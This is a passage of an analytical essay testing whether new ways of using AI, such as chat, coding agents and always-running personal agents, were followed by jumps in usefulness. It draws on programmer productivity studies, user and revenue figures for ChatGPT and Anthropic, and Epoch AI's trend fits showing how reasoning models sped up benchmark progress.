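METR considers these figures unreliable, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to give up AI for half their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR thinks the true speedup is probably higher. *Assessing heterogeneity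 in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data using assumptions chosen to favour large speedups and estimated a 20% speedup. The tools probably did become more helpful between the two trials, but the models and the agents both changed, so we can't tell from the trials which change was responsible.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records to follow 802 of its programmers over a much longer period, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) they merged into the product each month. Active programmers went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 by the end of the study.

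Not all of that was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they first used the tools, and used coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months to account for other changes at the company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two methods that compared adopters only with coworkers who had not yet adopted the tools gave average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They are confident that AI raised output but much less sure by how much.

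The gain also came gradually. Output rose by only about 12% when a programmer started using the tools. A simpler month-by-month estimate puts output at 1.5 times the old level after three months and twice the old level after nine. Programmers may have needed that time to learn to use the agents, but the models were also improving. When He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each new model, a made-up release date in August 2025 produced as large an effect as the real ones, so they can't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Even so, a gain that takes nine months to build up inside a company with an unlimited AI budget doesn't fit well with the idea that usefulness jumps as soon as an interface arrives.

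The company also had trouble checking the extra code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered the rest. Reversals of earlier changes did not become more common, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure is crude and misses many defects. Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per programmer in nine months.

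He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, since the company was unusually keen on AI. With the tools, output rose by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which is consistent with METR's first trial.

### Weak links

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reached users. The study covered more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private.

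Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. The total gain was 140% with agents that a programmer supervises and 180% with agents that work alone. Letting agents work alone therefore raised commits by only about 17% over supervised agents, though it sounds like the most radical change in how people work. This comparison is rough because the tools had different adopters and ran on different models. The autocomplete figures are from 2022 and the agent figures from 2025.

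The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. With all three kinds of tool, programmers produced 17 times as many lines of code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may have been worse, or users may not have found them yet.

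Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort such as reviewing. If incoming output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ).

Here θ is how strongly the stage responds to a small increase in incoming work, and ρ depends on how easily that work can replace human effort. The GitHub data imply a ρ of −3, which means that incoming work is a poor replacement for human effort. If θ is 0.5, doubling the incoming code raises the stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code can achieve. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first doubling, and the next stage shrinks it again. The real limit is probably higher, because programmers who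 spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

The headline figures have several limitations. The programmers chose when to adopt AI and may have done so just before a busy period, although similar tests on two tools without AI showed very small effects. The data cover only public projects. The percentages are also averages across people. If one programmer goes from one commit to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Since AI helped less active programmers most, total commits probably rose by well below 180%. The estimate for releases covers only people who had published one in the 11 weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample.

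*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) suggests an even wider gap between how much code AI writes and how much it adds to programmers' output. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' output of code by 3.6%.

### Which gains can happen again

Once an interface has removed a chore, as agents have done with programmers' copying and pasting, no later product can save that time again. In the delegation example, specifying and checking still take eight minutes, so making them faster could save at most eight minutes. Raising the model's success rate from 50% to 100% would save another 30. Savings from better interfaces are level jumps, and they get harder to repeat as the remaining effort shrinks.

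But the same interface improvement can save more time later, when models can do longer tasks. Suppose a task takes time T by hand, the model succeeds with probability p, and specifying and checking the work take a fixed share k of T. The expected saving is then T(p − k). The new interface lowered k from 0.42 to 0.13, which saves an extra 17 minutes on a one-hour task and more than 11 hours on a 40-hour one. The larger saving appears only when models can do 40-hour tasks with reasonable reliability, so its timing depends on the model.

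Other gains can recur because better models keep bringing new abilities that existing products don't use. Software for managing a week-long project is useless with a model that gets lost after ten minutes, but it may be very useful with a later one. Training on human feedback, chain of thought and agents each drew on abilities that earlier products had left unused. Three or four such cases don't show that there will always be another, but they make it unlikely that agents already use everything current models can do.

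The studies of programmers suggest where to look for the next one. In the weak-link model, a tool that helps a little near the end of production can improve the final product more than a tool that helps a lot at the start. At the company that He and colleagues studied, writing code had become easy, and people could no longer keep up with reviewing it. A faster code-writing agent would mostly have lengthened the review queue. With the same model, a way for people to check the agent's work quickly and reliably could have let much more of that code reach users.

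## What followed each past addition

At least ten additions reached the public between 2021 and 2026, though people who argue for the hockey stick almost always cite ChatGPT and coding agents. To see how often a jump follows an addition, we need to know, for each one, when it came out, whether the model changed at the same time, what rose afterwards, and how quickly.

Hindsight is a problem, since anyone looking back from late 2026 knows which products won. Willison's yearly reviews help because he publishes them each December, before he can know what will happen next, and he admits his mistakes.

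AI companies often report revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it had almost no revenue before that.

### Code completion

GitHub released a preview of Copilot, its code-completion tool, in June 2021. Copilot ran on Codex, a model that was also new. OpenAI had made Codex by training a version of GPT-3 further on public code.

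Uptake was steady rather than sudden. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reported 1.3 million paying subscribers in January 2024, two and a half years after the preview. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted autocomplete produced more code.

In *Event horizon*, the blogger rob137 recalls Copilot, which he started using in the summer of 2022, as "autocomplete on steroids, occasionally magical". He noticed that Copilot treated comments in his code as requests, so he was in effect giving a model instructions in plain English some months before ChatGPT came out. But the first step change he "felt in [his] bones" was GPT-4, which was a better model rather than a new way of using one.

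### Chat

When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, its model was barely new. OpenAI (2022) said it had tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. The method was almost the same as for InstructGPT, which developers could already use. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, told him that the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, pointed out that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year.

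OpenAI released a closely related model, davinci-003, at about the same time as ChatGPT, but only ChatGPT became famous. Both belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*.

ChatGPT's release is the nearest thing in the record to a test of an interface on its own, but other things changed too. OpenAI had added conversations to the training data, and Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that they had a big positive effect. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answers as if this had happened, while ChatGPT replies that Columbus died in 1506. ChatGPT was also free, and OpenAI had never pitched the earlier models to the public. Because the chat window, friendlier replies and free access all arrived together, nobody can say how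 much each contributed to the craze, and Leike said of its cause, "honestly, we don't understand."

Use of ChatGPT clearly jumped after its release. In a press account that Willison (2023) quotes, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users in five days. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

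Growth after that first burst was much more regular. The table uses OpenAI's published figures for weekly active users, as collected by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

| Weekly users of ChatGPT | Date | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | November 2023 | |
| 200 million | August 2024 | 9 months |
| 400 million | February 2025 | 6 months |
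| 800 million | October 2025 | 8 months |
| 1.2 billion | September–October 2026 | 11 to 12 months |

The January 2023 estimate counted monthly users and the table counts weekly ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, ChatGPT cannot have grown nearly as fast in the rest of 2023 as it did in its first two months. From then until late 2025, its weekly users doubled every six to nine months, and then growth slowed. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a report that attributed the slowdown to stronger competition and a backlash against the GPT-5 model. OpenAI neared a billion weekly users seven months later than planned.

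Counting ChatGPT's users breaks the AI Impacts rule against measures that start from zero. The total number of people using any language model is a fairer measure, and it must have jumped too. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and no earlier language model had nearly as many users.

Free sign-ups are weak evidence of usefulness, so paying users are a better measure. Their number rose more gradually, from an estimated 15.5 million at the end of 2024 to about 35 million in mid-2025 and more than 59 million in February 2026. By December it had passed 100 million, or about one in twelve of all users.

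### Plugins and self-prompting agents

In March 2023 OpenAI added plugins that let ChatGPT call outside services such as travel sites. The underlying models stayed the same. OpenAI withdrew plugins about a year later, which suggests they did not cause a jump in usefulness.

Code Interpreter, one of the first plugins, lasted longer. It let ChatGPT write a Python program, run it in a sealed-off environment and read the result. In his review of 2025, Willison calls Code Interpreter his first exposure to the pattern behind coding agents.

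The same month, a developer released Auto-GPT, a program that gave GPT-4 a goal and had it repeatedly write its own next instruction. It drew a huge following on GitHub within weeks, but it did not come into everyday use. At the end of the following year, Willison (2024) wrote in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that agents "still haven't really happened yet" and had a feeling of "perpetually 'coming soon'".

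Auto-GPT ran a model in the same kind of loop that coding agents use. The basic design of coding agents was therefore public for nearly two years before Claude Code, but it brought no clear gain in usefulness in that time. This is the best evidence on the list that a new interface can arrive too early.

### Image input

OpenAI released GPT-4 Vision to developers in November 2023, and by the end of 2024 almost every major developer had a model that accepted images. These were new models, because a text-only model cannot accept a photograph.

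The new ability was cheap as well as widespread. Willison calculated that one of Google's small models could describe all 68,000 photographs in his personal library for $1.68. He thought people who complained of slowing progress often overlooked this kind of advance. But none of the public figures changed visibly with it. ChatGPT's weekly users took nine months to double after November 2023, which is at the slow end of its range of doubling times.

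Image *output* did much better. In March 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload a picture and describe how to change it. Willison credits the feature with 100 million sign-ups in a week and calls it the most successful consumer product launch ever. Many of the people who signed up may not have become regular users, since weekly users rose by only about 100 million between February and the end of March.

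The table below leaves this case out because ChatGPT could already make pictures and people still typed requests into the same chat window. This is a judgement call. Counting the feature as an addition would give a second clear jump in users, though driven largely by people turning their photographs into cartoons.

### Live voice

People could talk to ChatGPT from September 2023, but Willison calls this version "mostly an illusion". One program turned speech into text, the model answered in text, and another program read the answer aloud. OpenAI demonstrated a model that handled sound directly, GPT-4o, in May 2024, and released the new voice mode slowly in August and September. (Models that can listen and speak at once came later.)

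Willison found the new mode spectacular and used it a lot while walking his dog. In December OpenAI added live video, which let users point a phone at something and talk about it. Willison did not think people had felt the full effect yet.

ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 300 million between August and December 2024, somewhat faster than before. Voice may have helped, but OpenAI had also made GPT-4o free to everyone in May, after a year in which most free users had only a GPT-3.5-level model, and it released o1 in September. Because the three changes came within four months, we can't tell from the user count which one mattered, and there is no separate evidence that voice caused a jump.

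### Trained reasoning

With o1, previewed on 12 September 2024, only the model changed. Its use to ordinary people was unclear at first. In demonstrations it solved logic puzzles and counted the Rs in "strawberry", neither of which Willison needed in his daily work. That December, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, with an impressive benchmark result that had probably cost more than a million dollars in computing. Willison doubted that many people had problems worth spending that much to solve.

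A year later he had found that its use was in operating tools. A reasoning model can plan several steps, carry them out and change the plan when a result is unexpected. Models connected to a search engine had previously given questionable results, but by late 2025 GPT-5 Thinking could handle his more complex research questions. Reasoning models could also start from an error message and trace the fault through many layers of a program.

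The practical gain came perhaps nine months to a year after o1, largely through other products. Deep Research, for example, spent 15 minutes or more collecting material for a report and was popular in the first half of 2025. It fell out of fashion because newer reasoning models could do comparable work in a fraction of the time. Whether benchmark scores also rose faster after o1 is a separate, statistical question.

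### Computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, in which the model looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. It came with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model and the interface again changed together.

That model scored about 15% on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 61% eleven months later. Yet in December 2025, Willison named coding and search as the two kinds of agent that had broken through. He added that the science fiction assistant that does anything you ask had not appeared.

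Test scores for computer use rose fourfold, with little sign of a matching rise in usage. Computer use may still have its effect inside other products, such as the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, which each have a remote computer for browsing websites.

### Coding agents

Anthropic launched Claude Code quietly in February 2025, as the second item in a post about a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the start of that year, Willison had predicted that agents would not happen, because models treat whatever they read as true and so can't safely act for anyone. In December he said he had been half right, and he called the release of Claude Code the most impactful event of 2025.

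Claude Code earned money quickly. In mid-October, Inc. Russia (2025), citing Reuters, put its annual revenue run rate at almost $1 billion, and in early December Anthropic announced that it had passed $1 billion. vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025) says this took half a year, counting from a release in May, though it took nine months if counted from February.

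Almost all of this growth came before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Many customers evidently found Claude Code worth paying for well before the moment expert programmers remember as the leap.

Some testimony also suggests that the change in late 2025 went beyond coding. In January 2026, rob137 described a teacher who used language models to mark English homework. Within about a month, the marking had gone from needing a lot of correction to needing none. If that is right, a better model is the more likely explanation, since nothing suggests that she changed how she used it. But this is one blogger's report of one acquaintance, and he was unsure whether the models had crossed a threshold or become smarter in some discontinuous way.

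The interface also changed in 2025. OpenAI and Google released agents in May that worked on their own remote computers, and Anthropic followed in October. A programmer could start several jobs from a phone and look at the results later. Most agents on a personal computer ask permission before nearly every action, and Willison found that switching this off "feels like a completely different product", even though the model is the same. The November leap is therefore a less clear example of a better model in an old interface than it first appears.

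The next table gives Anthropic's revenue, which shows what happened on a larger scale. Most of the figures come from the company's IPO filings, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The values for the second half of 2025 are estimates calculated from the full-year total and a reported growth rate of about 1,200% over nine months.

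| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 2.1 times |
| July–September 2025 | about $1.4 billion | about 1.8 times |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | about 1.5 times |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 2.3 times |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times |
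| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times |

Revenue growth was slowing through 2025, sped up sharply for two quarters just after the release of Opus 4.5, and then fell back to about its earlier rate. This is roughly what a level jump looks like. If revenue had kept growing 1.5 times a quarter, it would have been a little over $6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The jump put revenue about eight months ahead of that baseline.

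The jump in Anthropic's revenue almost disappears when measured against steady tenfold annual growth, since it is equal to only about two months of growth at that rate. Revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024, before Claude Code existed, and 11.9-fold in 2025. If the fourth quarter of 2026 only equals the third, it will grow about elevenfold that year. The annual totals look like unbroken exponential growth, which coding agents may have sustained when it would otherwise have slowed.

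The surge did surprise Anthropic. In October 2025, weeks before Opus 4.5 came out, Inc. Russia reported that the company was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion in its optimistic case. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to almost $68 billion a year. Companies have reasons to give investors cautious numbers, but a gap that large suggests that something unforeseen happened.

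Not all of it was due to coding agents. The Tribune reports that Anthropic credited demand for its models and wider adoption by businesses, along with Claude Code and Claude Cowork, another product for complex tasks. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Agents process far more text than chat does, and customers generally pay by the amount of text, so spending per customer would rise steeply even if the value of each task did not. Still, businesses that increase their spending on a product this much usually find it useful.

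OpenAI's slower growth suggests that the new interface alone was not enough to produce growth like Anthropic's. OpenAI had its own coding agent, which improved at about the same time. Its run rate was $13 billion in August 2025, and by December 2026 it was bringing in $10 billion a quarter, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives a somewhat higher run rate of about $50 billion. By either figure, OpenAI's revenue grew three- or fourfold, while Anthropic's grew far more. OpenAI sells more to consumers, who had less use for a coding agent, and some of Anthropic's growth may have come at its rivals' expense.

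In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd looked at this problem in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, because it was growing tenfold a year while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing at that pace or slow towards OpenAI's. Its growth in the third quarter works out at 4.6-fold a year, close to OpenAI's rate.

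One quarter's results don't settle the matter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation, but also says exponential growth could continue. Todd had warned that a shortage of computing power would limit growth regardless of demand.

### Always-running personal agents

OpenAI introduced its "dots" in September 2026. A dot runs all the time and acts without a prompt. This is a new way of interacting with a language model, since the model can now start the exchange. A dot monitors a user's email and calendar, points out changes the user may have missed, and uses its own remote computer for tasks on the web. With permission, it can sign in to the user's accounts and make purchases, but the user has to confirm every payment.

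OpenAI's Dots agents seem to run on models the company already had. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, a dot chooses among models and hands larger jobs to existing products such as Codex.

It is too early to judge the effect of dots. ChatGPT grew from just over a billion weekly users in late August to 1.2 billion in September or October, around the time dots launched. Dots can hardly account for that growth, because until December only Pro subscribers, some businesses and people in a small test could use them. They can hardly account for ChatGPT's 100 million paying users either, because OpenAI disclosed that figure at the same briefing where it announced that dots were available on its $20 plan.

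Later figures will also need care, because dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise and a count of accounts with a dot would include many people who never asked for one. Enterprise customers pay nothing extra for dots until 13 January 2027, so the number who keep using them after that would be much better evidence.

### The count

| Addition | Did the model change at the same time? | What rose afterwards | How quickly | Result |
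|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion (June 2021) | Yes | Subscribers, and the output of programmers who adopted it | Over several years | Delayed rise (doubtful) |
| Chat (November 2022) | Slightly | Users | Within days | Clear jump |
| Plugins (March 2023) | No | Nothing clear | – | No visible jump |
| Self-prompting agents (March 2023) | No | Attention from developers | Within weeks, without lasting use | No visible jump |
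| Image input (November 2023) | Yes | Nothing clear | – | No visible jump |
| Live voice (August–September 2024) | Yes | Perhaps users | Within months | No visible jump (doubtful) |
| Trained reasoning (September 2024) | Yes, entirely | Usefulness for search and coding | After about a year | Delayed rise (doubtful) |
| Computer use (October 2024) | Yes | Test scores | Within a year | No visible jump (doubtful) |
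| Coding agents (February 2025) | Yes, and again in November | Revenue | Within months, then faster after about a year | Delayed rise |
| Personal agents (September 2026) | Apparently not | Too early to tell | – | No visible jump (doubtful) |

One addition was followed by a clear jump, three by delayed rises (two of them doubtful) and six by no visible jump (three of them doubtful). The premise that jumps followed past additions is therefore false as a general rule. It holds for chat, and for coding agents if a delay of most of a year is acceptable.

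The table's delayed rises for trained reasoning and coding agents are also partly the same event, because much of the gain from trained reasoning came through coding agents.

For coding agents, the wait before the leap of November 2025 depends heavily on the starting date. The wait is more than two and a half years from Code Interpreter and Auto-GPT in early 2023, but nine months from the release of Claude Code in February 2025. If the real addition was a *reliable* coding agent, it can be dated to November 2025 itself, which leaves no wait. Even Willison has emphasized different events, picking out the February release at the end of 2025 and the November model in 2026.

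Using the last of those dates makes coding agents a second clear jump among the eleven additions, and counting the image feature of March 2025 would make a third. But people can choose that date for coding agents only because they already know when the jump came, so they could not have used it to predict the jump.

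## Whether reasoning models bent the trend

Trained reasoning took most of a year to become useful in everyday work, but it affected test scores much sooner. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the best models began to improve roughly twice as fast as before on several measures. Reasoning models are the best available case of an addition that changed the trend, because analysts have tested their effect on capability more closely than that of any other addition.

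### Eight curves and four measures

The main test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

Epoch AI built the last two indexes with a method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The mathematics index assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers at once.

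Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as time in years.

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The rate of progress never changed |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest | Reasoning brought a jump, a new rate, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at the date that fits best | The rate changed once at most |
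| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Progress speeds up, but more and more gently |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate keeps rising, and p sets how quickly |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The rate grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite on a particular date |

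Flexible curves usually match past data better than rigid ones, even when they are useless for forecasting. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted the scores of models it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to scores up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with later scores. It then added the next model and repeated the process until no models were left. It had decided in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, one of which stops a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. Finally, it checked whether leaving out a model or a short stretch of data would change which curve ranked first.

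Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

Epoch AI also had the benefit of hindsight when it tested the reasoning split in 2026, since it was obvious by then that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in September 2024 could not have drawn the second line, because a line needs at least two points and the first reasoning models had only just come out.

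WeirdML V2 was the exception and showed no sign of acceleration, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

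The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. This matters for the hockey-stick claim because most office work is hard to check.

### The size of the bend

In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with six for the best non-reasoning models. As a rule of thumb, five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling about every 130 days. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a page of AI charts, shows nearly the same rate for METR's 50% horizon, which has doubled every 129 days since 2023.

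The published trend lines also let us separate the jump from the change in slope. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the old line at about 132.6, a jump of about 4.7 points, or nearly nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, about 18 points above where the old line would have been. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap, and the steeper slope for the rest.

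Pairs of closely related models give independent evidence for the jump. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and then trained the same base model to reason. It released the resulting model, R1, less than four weeks after V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one of its Qwen3 models on the same day, and the "thinking" version scored 5.7 points higher than the other. These gains are close to the gap between Epoch AI's lines, and differences in model size or release date can't explain them.

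No such pairs exist for the slope. The two lines overlap for less than six months, because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Comparing the lines therefore mostly means comparing two periods, and much else changed between them, including how much companies spent.

### An earlier break?

The trend may also have changed before o1. Two joined lines fit the record-setting models on METR's chart better than one line does, even after a statistical penalty for the extra complexity. The date where the lines meet is estimated from the data. When the fit is repeated a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, the median date is late April 2024, almost five months before o1-preview. Several models without trained reasoning also lie on the faster line.

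Breaks of this kind are hard to date, especially when the two slopes are similar. Half of the estimated dates fall between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty falls at the start of 2023 or earlier. An earlier study by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October.

Joined lines also can't show a jump. If scores jump in September and then rise more steeply, two joined lines can match them only by meeting before September. In Epoch AI's figures, the line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the line for other models in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. A jump in September would therefore produce an estimated break in roughly the spring. Fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning avoids this problem, and on METR's data that fit also points to reasoning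 as the cause.

Even so, the scores of individual models leave some doubt. The best non-reasoning score rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year it rose by 11 points, almost as fast as the reasoning models' scores. Part of that rise came before o1, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 130 in June 2024. METR's time horizon showed a similar pause, at about four minutes for both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

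The average of six points a year thus combines one flat year and one fast one. Some of the apparent bend may be the end of a pause while other companies caught up with GPT-4. The pause can't explain all of it, though. Epoch AI's older data put GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022, so the best score rose by only about four points a year over the two years before Claude 3 Opus.

The early rise may have happened because Anthropic was already using reinforcement learning on programming tasks when it trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was unusually good at programming and did about as well as o1 on some programming tasks. Cleaner training data is another possible cause. Training on human feedback came too early to be the cause, because OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT in 2022.

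Forecasts depend heavily on the date of the break. METR's horizon grows about sevenfold a year on a line that starts in 2023. On a line that starts in 2024, it grows about sixteenfold a year, which means it doubles about every three months.

### Three changes that came together

The term "reasoning model" covers at least three changes. Epoch AI notes that within a few months companies used more reinforcement learning, applied more computing power to each answer (inference compute), and released models that write out their reasoning before they reply.

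The three are hard to separate because each leads to the next. On hard problems, reinforcement learning tends to favour a long chain of working. Each word of that working takes computing power, so longer reasoning uses more. The extra computing power would be of little use without the training, because the model would tend to ramble or repeat its mistakes. The DeepSeek pair shows the combined effect of all three, but not how much each contributed.

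Experiments could better separate the effects of inference compute and training. Researchers could test one reasoning model with several limits on how long it reasons, which would vary the inference compute while keeping the training fixed. They could also train copies of a model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and hold them all to the same reasoning length. Companies probably have such results for their own models, but the public scores mostly come from finished products.

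Knowing what caused the steeper slope would help forecasters judge whether it will last. If reinforcement learning caused it, part of the gain may have come from raising reinforcement learning's share of training compute from almost nothing. A company can't keep doubling that share, so progress could slow again once the share nears its maximum. If the gain came from longer reasoning, the limit would be how much people will pay and how long they will wait.

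### Coding agents and the straight line

The ECI did not turn upward again as coding agents spread in 2025 and 2026, at least up to the summer of 2026, though it should have if every major addition bent the trend. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and each lies within about 2.2 points of the same straight line, which is less than two months of progress. No model set a new record between June and mid-August, when the best score was two points below the line.

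The models that programmers remember as the breakthrough hardly stand out by score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, but GPT-5 had already scored 150 in August. GPT-5.1 scored slightly less than either. When Willison's coding agent began to get most things right, the model it used was more than four points below Epoch AI's trend line.

Anthropic's revenue then rose sharply while capability kept improving at the same rate. This is strong evidence that usefulness can jump without a change in the general rate of progress, as we would expect from a threshold effect. A forecaster who followed only the ECI would have had no warning of the surge. The opposite happened in 2024, when capability began improving faster but everyday use changed little for months.

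The ECI also may not have captured reliability over long tasks, which matters a great deal to people using coding agents but may barely affect an average over many benchmarks. Opus 4.5 could have been exceptionally reliable on long tasks but ordinary in most other respects.

Later data show signs of an upturn. Globaia gives the record as 174 in November 2026, set by Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's line, drawn from the earlier data, would put the record at about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Epoch AI has since recalculated the whole index, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. One model at the edge of the range isn't enough to show a new trend, but a second such result would be hard to dismiss.

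### The Mythos jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public at first. It used the same kinds of interface as earlier models. Some early testers could leave it alone with a job for many hours, but this was because it worked well inside an existing kind of agent. Mythos is therefore a useful example of a jump in capability without a new way of interacting with the model.

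The evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. On this index, Mythos was 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was only one point above the line, so at that stage the jump seemed limited to one model.

Anthropic also estimated how much its progress had sped up, but the estimate depended on where the new trend began. The rate had risen 1.9-fold if the trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure was higher because the new line covered only the two months before Mythos.

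Todd was unsure whether there had been a jump. He noted that outside observers thought Mythos followed the existing trend on the public ECI, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both estimates used Anthropic's own data, so the public estimate was not an independent check.

The jump has several possible explanations. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from AI, but would not publish the details. Mythos also belongs to a new class of models, larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspected that a bigger or better first stage of training was responsible, and guessed that Mythos took about 10²⁷ calculations to train. But that roughly matches the long-run trend in training compute for the industry's largest models, so size explains the jump only if Anthropic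 had previously been behind that trend. Anthropic may also have tuned Mythos to the kinds of tests in its own index.

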